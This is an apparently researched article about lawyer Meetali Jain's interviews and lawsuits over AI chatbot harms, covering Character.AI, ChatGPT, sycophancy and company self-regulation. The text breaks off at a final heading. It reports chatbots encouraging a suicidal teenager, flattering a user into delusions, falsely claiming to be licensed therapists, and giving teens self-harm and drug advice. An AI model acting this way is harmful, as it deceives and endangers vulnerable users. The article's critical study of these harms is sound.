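# Meetali Jain's public interviews on AI chatbot harms and accountability

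## Who is Meetali Jain, and where has she spoken about chatbots?

Meetali Jain is a human rights lawyer who founded and directs Tech Justice Law (TJL), a US nonprofit that sues technology companies on behalf of people who say the companies' products harmed them. She is best known for lawsuits that blame AI chatbots for deaths, self-harm and mental breakdowns. The first came in October 2024, when Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. By May 2026 plaintiffs had brought more than two dozen such suits against chatbot makers, and Jain was involved in nearly half of them, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. Three months later TIME included her in its list of the 100 most influential people in AI,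 and her entry, *Meetali Jain* (2026), presents her as the go-to attorney for people with such claims.

Character.AI lets users create characters and talk with them. Journalists usually call it a companion chatbot, meaning one that plays a friend, partner, therapist or fictional character in a continuing conversation. The company objects to the label, and said in a statement to Marketplace's *Can close connections with AI chatbots harm kids?* (2025) that other firms offer AI companions and that its own business is "AI entertainment". Jain's lawsuits rely heavily on product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning.

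### From Guantanamo to chatbots

According to Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team*, Jain began her career representing detainees accused of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, some of them held at the US prison at Guantanamo Bay. She also organised in South Asian and Muslim communities living with surveillance and racial profiling. She has also worked at two law firms, clerked for a US federal judge and a justice of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and taught in law clinics in both countries.

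She discussed those years at some length in *EVAP Ep 50 Meetali Jain* (2025), an episode of the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's podcast about preventing mass violence. She said the work was personal because people in her own South Asian communities were among the targets. By her account, the government did the watching then, and over the next two decades it handed much of that job to the largest technology companies or came to share it with them. A lawyer with that history could easily come to see a software company as holding power over people and needing legal limits, much as a state does.

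Jain began working on technology after the 2016 US presidential election drew her attention to disinformation. In 2017, as campaign and legal director at the online campaigning group Avaaz, she started working on false and harmful content around the world. She and her colleagues documented hate speech on Facebook in India and elsewhere and sent the company spreadsheets of posts. She recalled that Facebook would take down perhaps a third of them. She compared the exercise to Whack-a-Mole and came to believe that advocates should challenge a product's design instead of individual pieces of content. Her chatbot lawsuits also challenge the product's design, using particular messages as evidence.

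In 2021 she moved to Reset Tech, where she worked mainly on US technology law and policy. Frustrated by the fate of technology bills, she turned back towards the courts and founded TJL (called the Tech Justice Law Project in its early documents) in 2023. She planned for TJL to support lawsuits that private lawyers or state attorneys general had already brought, by finding experts and filing amicus briefs, which put the views of outsiders before a court. Jain did not expect it to run its own cases so soon, and she describes herself as having "accidentally" become a technology litigator.

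Garcia's request for help in the spring of 2024 changed the plan. In Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), a podcast episode released within weeks of the filing, Jain recalled an email that arrived on a Friday afternoon, about two months after Sewell's death in February. She called Garcia and knew "within minutes" that this was the case her organisation had been expecting. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) puts the first contact a few weeks later, in May.

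A year after the podcast, she told the story differently to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. She said she put down the phone and started looking up what Character.AI was, because the chatbots she remembered were rule-based ones used for customer service. When she asked around, a youth organisation told her it already knew about the app because its members' peers were using it. This account gives the impression that she was catching up with teenagers, whereas the earlier one suggested she was waiting for a test case. They can both be true if she expected some generative AI product to harm a child but didn't know which one, which is roughly what she told TIME.

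Jain believes other lawyers had already turned Garcia down because they assumed the company would get the case dismissed. TJL took it on with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm, and that December the two organizations also sued Character.AI on behalf of two families in Texas.

Clients have since come to Jain in several ways. Matt and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died in April 2025 after months of discussing suicide with OpenAI's ChatGPT. A friend put the couple in touch with Jain, according to Oman Observer's *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*, another reprint from the New York Times. Jain herself contacted Leila Turner-Scott, soon after Turner-Scott told reporters about her son, Sam Nelson, who died after asking ChatGPT for advice on taking drugs. Turner-Scott, who is also a lawyer, hesitated. She told the New York Times that with lawsuits,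 often "it's just the lawyers who win". By the time she and her husband sued OpenAI in May 2026, Jain employed four lawyers.

### The interviews and the quotations

Jain's public statements about chatbots start with the press release that the Tech Justice Law Project published on the Garcia suit. In it, she said of Character.AI that "the deception is by design". Since then she has given at least eight long interviews and a larger number of short quotes.

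Jain and her client Garcia gave two of the long interviews together. They appeared for 73 minutes in On with Kara Swisher's *Did a Chatbot Cause Her Son’s Death?* (2024) and spoke with the host Taylor Owen in Machines Like Us' *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son’s Death?* (2025). In Tech Policy Press' panel *AI Companions and the Law* (2025), Jain joined Clare Huntington of Columbia Law School and Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX Center to discuss the law and the need for much more research on how people interact with AI.

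In other interviews she was the only guest. Stephanie Hughes interviewed her for Marketplace Tech, a public-radio programme not produced by NPR. She also appeared on POWER Perspective, the South African talk-radio programme hosted by Tessa Dooms, for *ChatGpT’s Mental Health Costs Are Adding Up*. The atrocity-prevention podcast has the fullest account of her career, but most of its half hour is about social media, hate speech and data protection. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism filmed a conversation with her for Misaligned, a video series about the dangers of AI, and also wrote it up.

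The topics Jain discusses in interviews have changed with her cases. Through the winter of 2024 and into the spring of 2025, she talked mostly about children on Character.AI. On POWER Perspective, she discussed delusions in people who had spent long hours with ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and by the summer of 2026 she was describing an adult client, Jacob Irwin, whose delusions she attributes to ChatGPT. She is therefore a better source on the problems people bring to lawyers than on chatbot use in general.

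The short quotations come from news reports, usually on the day of a filing or a company announcement. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), an NPR report on the Texas suit, briefly quotes an interview in which she called it "preposterous" to advertise Character.AI as suitable for young teenagers. The report gets the name of her organisation wrong. She also spoke about the suit to Popular Science for *AI chatbot suggested a teen kill his parents, lawsuit claims*. When the Raines sued, CBS News and Rolling Stone quoted her, and Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP in the News* collects the coverage. A few weeks later she commented on chatbots and minors to Fortune (2025).

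The New York Times quoted Jain directly in a May 2026 report. Its long August 2025 report on Adam Raine explains how his parents found her but does not quote her. A CNN interview with her is hard to find. The network covered the Texas suit in December 2024, but Clare Duffy's *An autistic teen's parents say Character.AI said it was OK to kill them* neither names nor quotes her.

Jain or her staff also prepared some texts in advance. When Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18, she issued Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI’s New Age Restriction* (2025) and sent written comments that appeared in Fortune (2025). The same month, she testified before a Georgia State Senate study committee, which Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* lists among her appearances.

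| Date | Where | Form |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tech Justice Law Project | Press statement on the Garcia suit |
| November 2024 | Center for Humane Technology, on Your Undivided Attention | Long interview, with Camille Carlton |
| December 2024 | On with Kara Swisher | Long interview, with Megan Garcia |
| December 2024 | Michigan Public, carrying NPR | Short quotation from an interview |
| December 2024 | Popular Science | Short quotation |
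| January 2025 | Machines Like Us | Long interview, with Megan Garcia |
| March 2025 | Marketplace | Interview, edited transcript |
| June 2025 | Tech Policy Press | Panel of three, 55 minutes |
| Probably 2025 | POWER Perspective | Radio interview |
| August 2025 | Oman Observer, carrying the New York Times | Named, not quoted |
| August 2025 | CBS News and Rolling Stone, in the digest by the Tech Justice Law Project | Short quotations |
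| September 2025 | Fortune | Short quotation |
| October 2025 | Tech Justice Law Project and Fortune | Written statements |
| October 2025 | Georgia State Senate, as listed by Tech Justice Law | Testimony |
| December 2025 | Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect | Long interview, dated by its transcript |
| May 2026 | The Star, carrying the New York Times | Quotations in a report |
| July 2026 | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, for Misaligned | Long interview, video and article |
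| August 2026 | TIME | Quotations in a profile |

### An advocate who is also a source

Jain gives interviews as part of her work on her cases, and has said so from the start. In November 2024 she described the Garcia suit as one part of a larger effort that included talks with legislators and regulators, public dialogue and "creating narrative about the case". Garcia, also a lawyer, wanted above all to warn other parents. Jain's model was the campaign for social media reform, in which bereaved parents and affected children spoke out together and demanded that officials listen. "I really see us as storytellers," she told TIME, explaining that the stories let lawmakers, attorneys general and courts see how the harms come about.

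This way of working is defensible because conversations with a chatbot are private, so parents and legislators have little chance of seeing a bad one until a family makes it public. In Jain's view, public debate about AI harm had been mostly hypothetical before the Garcia case, and one well-documented case can show that a harm is possible. But lawyers choose cases for their strength, so the cases they bring don't show how common the harm is. Jain also owes her clients loyalty and confidentiality, so she shouldn't be expected to volunteer facts that would weaken their claims.

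Some of her hosts share her aims, most clearly the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for changes in how companies design technology. The nonprofit does not represent Garcia, but it is close to the case. Tech Justice Law names itself and the Social Media Victims Law Center as the lawyers for Sewell's parents. Camille Carlton, the Center for Humane Technology's policy director, appeared beside Jain on its podcast and spoke of "our testing" of Character.AI and "our assertion" that the developer should be liable. When a judge let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025, the Center for Humane Technology and Tech Justice Law responded jointly in the former's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. The nonprofit had a formal role in the Raine suit, and the press release from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) credits it with technical expertise.

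The November 2024 episode is best read as the plaintiffs' side of the case, presented by people who supported it. The host, Tristan Harris, asked what "we really want" from the litigation and closed by urging listeners to spread word of the case. He did raise the objection that Sewell might already have been vulnerable, and Jain granted that other factors may have been at work in his life. The episode includes no reply from Character.AI or Google.

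Most of the news outlets asked the companies for a response. Character.AI told Swisher, Owen, NPR and Marketplace that it does not comment on pending litigation, and described its safety features in general terms. Google told Swisher that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. The companies had ordinary legal reasons for saying little, but this leaves the public record with detailed allegations from Jain and hardly any detailed answers to them.

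Jain is often the source of the facts as well as the argument. She told Rolling Stone that Adam Raine used the word "suicide" about 200 times in his exchanges with ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT used it more than 1,200 times. OpenAI could dispute these numbers if they are wrong, but the Raines declined to give the New York Times the full transcript, so outside readers have only counsel's count and the extracts in the complaint. Her estimate in the Misaligned interview that around 250 people had contacted TJL about harms they attribute to chatbots also comes from her own organisation.

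Repetition can also make the record look bigger than it is. Jain called chatbots "social media on steroids" in Fortune in September 2025, on the atrocity-prevention podcast that December, and again in July 2026. She was repeating one opinion, so the three appearances are not three separate pieces of evidence.

The short quotations also tend to lose her qualifications, so the long interviews are a much better guide to how sure she is of what she says. Fortune quoted her, without a hedge, as saying that releasing chatbots on minors is "an inherently dangerous thing". Six months earlier, when Marketplace asked how children use these apps, she said that much of the data had yet to surface, that her own figures were partly anecdotal, and that "scientific figures" did not exist yet. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, she offered a theory about why Character.AI had begun to tighten its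 rules, then called it conjecture.

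## How does she say chatbots harm children and adults?

Jain describes a similar pattern in case after case. Someone starts using a chatbot for an ordinary reason, the software behaves like a person, and the user grows attached to it. The conversations get longer, and the user loses touch with friends and family. The worst cases end in hospitalization or death.

She told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that people often begin by asking chatbots for holiday recommendations or dinner plans. According to a Tech Justice Law Project press release (2025), the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits that her organisation helped bring against OpenAI in November 2025 first wanted help with things like schoolwork, recipes and writing. These ordinary requests help explain why nobody around the user worries at first. Nearly everyone starts this way, so the requests don't help predict who will come to harm.

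### Sewell Setzer's ten months

Sewell used Character.AI from April 2023 until his death in February 2024. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Jain described the conversations her team had been able to see. In the earliest ones, which she called "very benign," he asked various bots factual questions and bantered with them. Then he began a long role play with a bot based on Daenerys Targaryen, a character from Game of Thrones, in which he played Daenero, her twin brother and lover. Daenerys was violated in the story, and Jain says Sewell really believed he had failed to protect her.

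Months before he died, Sewell wrote that he was tired of his life and wanted to live in Daenerys's world. The bot's replies urged him to come and asked him to promise not to become attracted to any woman in his own world. When he wrote about suicide, some replies discouraged him and others asked about his plans. Jain said her team found no message pointing him to help or notifying his parents. In the last exchange, which police found on his phone, he suggested he could come home right away, and the bot's reply encouraged him.

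Jain calls this grooming. On its own, "come home" is a line from a romance, and a language model could produce it by continuing the story. Her argument is stronger when it draws on the earlier months of conversation, in which Sewell had written about suicide and about leaving his life for the chatbot's. Anyone reading the whole conversation would have seen a second meaning in the phrase.

One detail complicates Jain's emphasis on deception. When Garcia noticed her son absorbed in his phone and asked who he was talking to, he said it was "just an AI bot", not a person, and she felt relieved (Greenfield, 2024, *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old's suicide, mom's lawsuit alleges*). He may have said this to reassure her, but if he believed it, he fell in love knowing it was a bot and would have learned nothing new from a disclaimer.

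### Jacob Irwin and the theory of time

Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity professional from Wisconsin, was 30 when he sued OpenAI. Jain told the Bureau that ChatGPT "repeatedly told and assured" him he had discovered a way to bend time and could use it to help his grandfather and people who were ill. Irwin repeatedly doubted this, but ChatGPT assured him that he had "surpassed the intelligence of Galileo and Turing and Einstein". After he confided in ChatGPT about a breakup, it also suggested that his discovery would make him more desirable to future partners.

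Irwin sensibly asked whether his extraordinary idea was true, but he asked the same program that had been praising it, so he never got a second opinion. Jain says he was later held involuntarily in medical and mental health facilities several times, and she credits his mother's persistence for his survival. OpenAI's reply to the Bureau did not address his case. A spokesperson called such situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the company had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

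The press usually calls cases like Irwin's "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. Jain prefers "AI-facilitated delusions". Her term is narrower, since psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking, and "facilitated" leaves room for other causes. Her organisation, the Tech Justice Law Project, has been less careful. Its page on the seven cases describes delusional disorders "induced by" ChatGPT, which is a much stronger claim about cause.

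Jain distinguishes delusions of romance, of scientific breakthrough and of being a spiritual messiah. She doesn't claim they all develop at the same pace, and one of her organisation's cases doesn't fit the gradual pattern well. Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, used ChatGPT for emails and work tasks for nearly two years without trouble. In his amended complaint, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleges that the product then changed "without warning" and that he became delusional in May 2025, with no history of mental illness. If so, a change in the software mattered more in his case than a slowly deepening attachment.

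### Human manners and constant agreement

Jain's explanation relies mainly on two features. The first is anthropomorphic design, meaning choices that make software seem human. Her fellow guest Camille Carlton explained this most fully on the podcast, describing bots that apologised for a slow reply by saying they had been having dinner, and voices that said "um". Jain made the point more briefly in the November 2025 press release, where she accused ChatGPT of "mimicking humans to gain trust and keep users engaged".

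Such features can affect people who know they are using a machine. Bhat and Long, who audited the design of leading chatbots, distinguish emotional plausibility from emotional truth. They say simulated typing, recall of earlier conversations and an affirming tone make a system seem to understand when it does not. This explanation fits Sewell's case better than the idea that he mistook a program for a woman.

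The second feature is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong or at risk. Jain gives a clear example when she describes Irwin's case, without using the term. On the podcast, the host, Tristan Harris, raised the topic, and in the press release the word "sycophantic" appears outside Jain's quotation.

Sycophancy can arise without anyone wanting to manipulate users, because companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and people like to be agreed with. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones.

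Experimental evidence suggests that this agreement affects people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again. The experiments dealt with quarrels, so they can't show that flattery causes delusions, but they support the parts of Jain's account in which agreement hardens people's views and makes them want to come back.

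Jain sees the same pattern in ChatGPT, Character.AI and smaller platforms, although only some of these are sold as companions. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) takes a similar view, tracing the risks to the underlying technology and to design features such as sycophancy. It finds little point in separate policies for companion chatbots and general chatbots that people use for company.

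### The intimacy economy

Jain gives an economic explanation for why companies build such products. In her Marketplace interview, she described a shift from the attention economy of social media to an "intimacy economy, or relationship economy". Social media companies profit by holding people's attention, whereas chatbot companies, in her view, profit from emotional attachment and present their products as a cure for loneliness. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) develops a similar idea at length, arguing that AI companions turn intimacy into a commodity because users form deep attachments to something that cannot return them.

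Subscriptions alone may not make users' attachment profitable, because a lonely subscriber who chats all day could easily cost more in computing power than the subscription brings in. Jain's interviews suggest two other ways to profit. Long hours of use impress investors, and she told Marketplace that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had boasted of Character.AI users averaging two hours a day. The conversations are also valuable as training data. On the podcast, she said that young people's "innermost thoughts and feelings" are hard to obtain and command a premium.

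Jain calls chatbots "social media on steroids", meaning that they do graver harm than social media, and do it faster. Chatbot conversations are also harder to supervise than public posts because they are private. Her cases make the comparison plausible, but she has not offered figures that compare the two technologies.

The best trial of the link with loneliness partly supports her. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. But participants chose how long to use it, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it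 more. They were also required to use it for only about five minutes a day, far less than the use in Jain's cases.

Other research has found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over one week, participants felt less lonely after each session. Jain conceded on the podcast that chatbots might have beneficial uses, "but certainly not for children". A week-long study would not detect whether a product that makes someone feel better every evening leaves them with fewer friends a year later.

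### Her team's tests and the bots in Sewell's likeness

Jain said her team also ran multiple rounds of tests on Character.AI, creating characters with explicit instructions not to be sexual or engage in kissing. She said the model overrode these instructions within minutes. Users could set a character's name, picture and general description, but every character ran on the company's own language model. Jain and Carlton concluded that the company was responsible for what the characters did, regardless of what users had asked for.

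The team also talked to "psychologist" and "therapist" bots, which the app's homepage recommended. A notice on the screen warned that everything was made up, but within minutes the bots insisted that they were real, licensed professionals with doctorates. Jain said the testers sometimes wondered whether a person had taken over. Other bots advertised help with suicidal feelings. When a tester repeatedly wrote about wanting to die, no helpline notice appeared, and the bot often returned to the subject after the tester had moved on.

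Lawyers ran these tests for a lawsuit, and Jain did not say on the podcast how many conversations they involved or what the testers typed. The tests are good evidence that the app could behave this way in 2024, but they can't show how often it did so with ordinary teenagers. By March 2025, Character.AI was telling Marketplace that it served under-18s a separate, more restrictive model.

That same month Garcia discovered a bot based on her dead son. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reports that her lawyers searched the app and found several more, with his name and picture and a call feature that used his voice. One greeted users with "Get out of my room, I'm talking to my AI girlfriend". Jain said the team was "horrified". Character.AI removed the bots for breaking its terms of service, and said users create hundreds of thousands of characters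 every day.

Jain had tried one of these bots and told the Bureau that its voice was "eerily similar". She said that when she asked about his grieving family, the bot answered that he missed them too but could help more people "in this consciousness". The episode shows how easily a stranger could imitate a son the family had lost, though it isn't evidence of how a user comes to harm.

Jain told Marketplace that chatbots are not sentient or independent, and that people can control them. She said users experience "design decisions made by developers on the back end". She is right that people choose how to train a model, whether it remembers past conversations and when a helpline notice appears. But nobody at the company writes the individual replies, and in her own test, a model ignored plain instructions. Developers have stronger tools than the users who create characters, but their control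 is still imperfect, and releasing a product in that condition is the decision that is most clearly theirs.

### Why children worry her most

Jain's main reason for concern about children is their stage of development. She told the Bureau that their prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in judgement and self-control, is still developing. In the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, she argued that marketing Character.AI to young teenagers ignored their emotional immaturity. She also fears that children who practise relationships on a bot will not learn to form them with people.

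Research on these harms is at an early stage. The psychologist Mitchell Prinstein, who urged the US Senate to act on chatbots in September 2025, noted in his written testimony that some of the papers he relied on were preprints or preliminary data (Prinstein, 2025). Jain's figures on young users are also rough. She told Marketplace that an estimated 60% of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users were between 13 and 25. That range includes adults aged 18 to 25, so the estimate gives little idea of how many users were children.

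Jain also thinks people can be at risk for reasons other than being young. She listed people who are neurodivergent, disabled, recovering from surgery or caring for a newborn, because they may be isolated and looking for company online.

### About 250 people, most of them men

Jain estimated that about 250 people contacted her organisation between May 2024 and July 2026. Roughly 80% were men. She said people at the height of an obsession or delusion were spending "up to 10, 12, 16 hours a day" with a chatbot.

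None of these figures gives a rate of harm. The people who wrote to her had usually decided that a chatbot was to blame and had heard of a lawyer who took such cases. About half of American adults use a chatbot, according to a Pew survey cited on a podcast from the Ryan Institute, so 250 is tiny by comparison. It is also surely an undercount, since most people with a complaint never contact a lawyer. Laura Reiley and Jonathan Rottenberg chose not to sue after their daughter's death and campaigned for changes to the industry instead (MPR News, 2026).

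The share of men is even harder to interpret. Men may be more vulnerable, may use chatbots more heavily, or may be more likely to recognise themselves in news stories about men like Irwin. The Bureau's summary went too far in saying that chatbot addiction is "especially prevalent among boys and men". The idea does have some independent support, as the children's media group Common Sense Media lists males among those most at risk from AI companions.

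Jain told Marketplace that the two-hour average looked "quite modest" beside the six to eight hours a day that families had reported to her. But some people may use the app for eight hours a day even if the average is two, and the families who call a lawyer are likely to be those of heavy users.

OpenAI has much better data. In October 2025 it reported that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of mania or psychosis, which The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* scaled up to nearly 700,000 people. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* cites the company's figure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Even a tiny percentage of ChatGPT's users is a great many people. But the figures are for people in distress, and include many who would have been unwell without a chatbot and some whom it may have helped.

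MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* describes how an MIT team, which had no access to company data, used chatbots to play vulnerable users based on 18 publicly reported cases. Other outside researchers have studied chat logs that people sent to the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*. The group's founder, Etienne Brisson, also works with Jain, and according to The Hustle, their partnership led to a series of her lawsuits. Some of the research on delusions and some of her cases may therefore draw on the same pool of people, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

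### Users who were already vulnerable

On the podcast, Harris raised the objection that these people were already unwell or unhappy. Jain conceded that other factors may have played a part in Sewell's case, but maintained that the character drew him into a fantasy in which he had to be its hero and join it. Her claim that the chatbot contributed to his death is easier to defend than a claim that it was the only cause. But we can't tell from his chat logs whether he would have lived without it.

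In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre describes psychosis linked to chatbot use as rare and more likely in people with an existing disorder, but possible in others, typically after hours of use. The cause can be hard to identify, even in a detailed case. The case report *You’re Not Crazy* describes a woman who developed new delusions while using ChatGPT, including a belief that she could communicate with her dead brother. She was also taking a stimulant, and her doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication after her doctors stopped the stimulant.

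Jain treats users' vulnerability as part of her complaint against chatbot companies. She argues that companies offering chatbots as a remedy for loneliness should expect lonely people to use them, and should design for the users most likely to believe what a chatbot tells them.

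## Why does she not trust AI companies to regulate themselves?

Jain's distrust of technology companies began with Facebook, years before she had heard of Character.AI. She told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that the genocide in Myanmar was largely instigated online, and that soon after it, in 2018 and 2019, she and her colleagues saw something similar building against Rohingya and other Muslims in Assam, a state in north-east India. Her team studied how common the hate speech was on Facebook and took the findings to the company's leadership and human rights staff, but she says the warning "fell on deaf ears".

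Facebook offered to let Jain's group become a "trusted partner" and help moderate the content. She found this "kind of ridiculous" because one of the world's richest companies was asking a very small nonprofit team to help do its job. She now calls negotiating with such companies "a fool's errand".

This is only her account, and Facebook may have meant the offer as a privilege, since local groups understand languages and politics that its own moderators don't. But Facebook would still have decided what to remove and when. That is Jain's main objection to self-regulation, in which companies set, test and enforce their own safety rules without binding outside oversight. She doesn't object to companies having rules, and in the same interview she asked for stronger corporate policies, as long as they were enforceable.

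The lesson only partly applies to chatbots. Facebook was policing posts by billions of strangers, whereas a chatbot company's own model writes the replies. The company therefore has less excuse for a harmful reply, but it can also correct a fault for every user at once, which might make talking to the company more worthwhile.

### A race to the bottom

Jain argues that AI companies have an incentive to launch early and keep people talking, and that they face few consequences when someone comes to harm. She told Marketplace in March 2025 that it was "kind of the Wild West", with no real repercussions "for designing in a race to the bottom". Her argument doesn't assume that anyone at these companies is malicious. If she is right, good intentions won't be enough, because a careful company risks losing its users to a careless one.

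She overstated the lack of repercussions, since she had already helped bring two lawsuits against Character.AI. The company also told Marketplace that its safeguards included the separate model for teenagers, stricter automatic filters for them, a narrower choice of characters, blocks on some users' messages and a pop-up with a suicide helpline.

Outside testers found that such safeguards often failed. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a parents' campaign group, tested the app by posing as children and logged 58 instances of harm related to mental health. One bot told a supposed child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. The count doesn't show how often this happens, but the filters were supposed to keep such replies from children.

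### Google's support and the app-store ratings

In her November 2024 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Jain argued that Google had made the risky launch of Character.AI possible. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google. As she understood it, Google then gave their start-up cloud computing and processors worth at least tens of millions of dollars. In August 2024 Google also agreed to a deal that she put at $2.7 billion, which included a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's language model.

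In Jain's reading, Google either quietly approved of the founders leaving to build the product, or knew the risks and supplied the computing anyway. Either way, she said, it "aided and abetted" what followed. Google denies any part in designing or managing the model. Selling computing power to a start-up is ordinary business, so her case depends on what Google knew. Her fellow guest Camille Carlton said that both founders had co-written a paper at Google about the dangers of making software seem human. That shows people at Google had thought about the problem, but not what those who approved the computing support expected Character.AI to do.

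Carlton also said that the founders left because Google would not release their chatbot. If so, Google did regulate itself, at least for a time, but a similar product reached children anyway. This account supports Jain's view better than the claim that Google planned everything does, because it shows that one company's restraint achieves little when its engineers can leave and launch elsewhere.

The app-store ratings are a simpler example. Jain said Apple and Google had listed Character.AI as suitable for everyone or for ages 12 and up until shortly before the interview, when the rating rose to 17. She presumed that someone at Character.AI had filled in a form to get the listing. She also agreed with the host, Tristan Harris, that Google's store had featured the app as an editor's pick for children.

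The podcast later corrected Jain's remark that some rival apps banned users under 18, noting that the main app stores set the limit at 17 (Center for Humane Technology, *What Can We Do About Abusive Chatbots?*, 2024). It did not correct her statement about the rating of 12.

Ratings mattered because little else kept children out. In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four companion chatbot companies to answer questions about their safeguards. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reported that none of them had robust age checks between July and September that year. They relied on store ratings, users' stated ages, or both. Character.AI was the only one of the four that directed users to help when it detected messages about self-harm.

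### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company would first limit them to two hours a day, then lower that limit, and introduce a new age-checking system. The company also planned to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with its characters. Jain's organisation described the change as raising the minimum age to 18, which was not quite right, because teenagers could stay on the app.

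In a statement published by the Tech Justice Law Project, Jain welcomed the change as a "good first step" but also called it "a classic move in the tech industry's playbook". Adapting the old Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things", she said companies "move fast, launch a product globally, break minds" and then make minimal changes.

"Minimal" understates the change for teenagers, who lost the app's main feature, and Jain had raised the idea of a moratorium on chatbots for under-18s on that same podcast. The word is accurate for adults, for whom nothing changed. She made this point in an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), saying that the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently". Matthew Bergman, whose firm worked with hers on the cases, was far more generous, saying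 that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company take responsibility in this way.

Jain also complained that the company had not explained how it would check users' ages or protect their privacy when it did, and had not addressed how suddenly losing a bot they depended on would affect teenagers. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at UC Berkeley, shared the concern about sudden loss and asked California to issue a public warning. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a Character.AI spokesperson replied that the company had consulted experts in teen safety, was reducing chat time gradually and had given users lists of mental health resources. The company had not ignored the problem, though four weeks is short notice for a child who depends on a bot.

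Her doubts about age checks proved reasonable. In a January 2026 lawsuit, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged that the restriction applied only to users who said they were under 18. According to eSafety, the company introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026, after the regulator had sent its questions.

One company's ban also can't stop teenagers from moving to other services. The law firm CMS notes that several small developers set up services for the users Character.AI had turned away and advertised them on social media, and that such services are generally much less safe. CMS sees this as a difficulty for legal bans too, so it does not simply support Jain's argument.

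### OpenAI retires GPT-4o

In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that many of Jain's clients blame for what happened to them. She responded more angrily than she had to Character.AI. In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), she said her lawsuits had "uncovered" that OpenAI knew the model was particularly dangerous "from the very beginning" and refused to delay its launch because it feared falling behind competitors.

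This is a serious accusation, and the statement quotes no internal document to support it. A California judge was only then combining thirteen of the lawsuits, so it isn't clear how many of OpenAI's internal records the plaintiffs' lawyers had seen. Jain pointed out that on GPT-4o's launch day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had compared it to the AI that a man falls in love with in the film *Her*. The comparison suggests that Altman saw human-like charm as a selling point, but it doesn't show that he expected the charm to injure anyone. Until records of OpenAI's pre-launch testing settle the matter, "knew" remains an allegation.

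Her claim is easier to support for the months before GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI had briefly withdrawn the model when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying subscribers. The model was still available in January 2026, months after the first families sued, and by then OpenAI knew what people were alleging, whether or not it believed them.

Outside tests can show how ChatGPT behaved, but not what OpenAI knew. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour, but often then gave detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. OpenAI replied that harmless conversations "can shift into more sensitive territory" and that its work was continuing, as reported in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*.

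### ChatGPT for Teens

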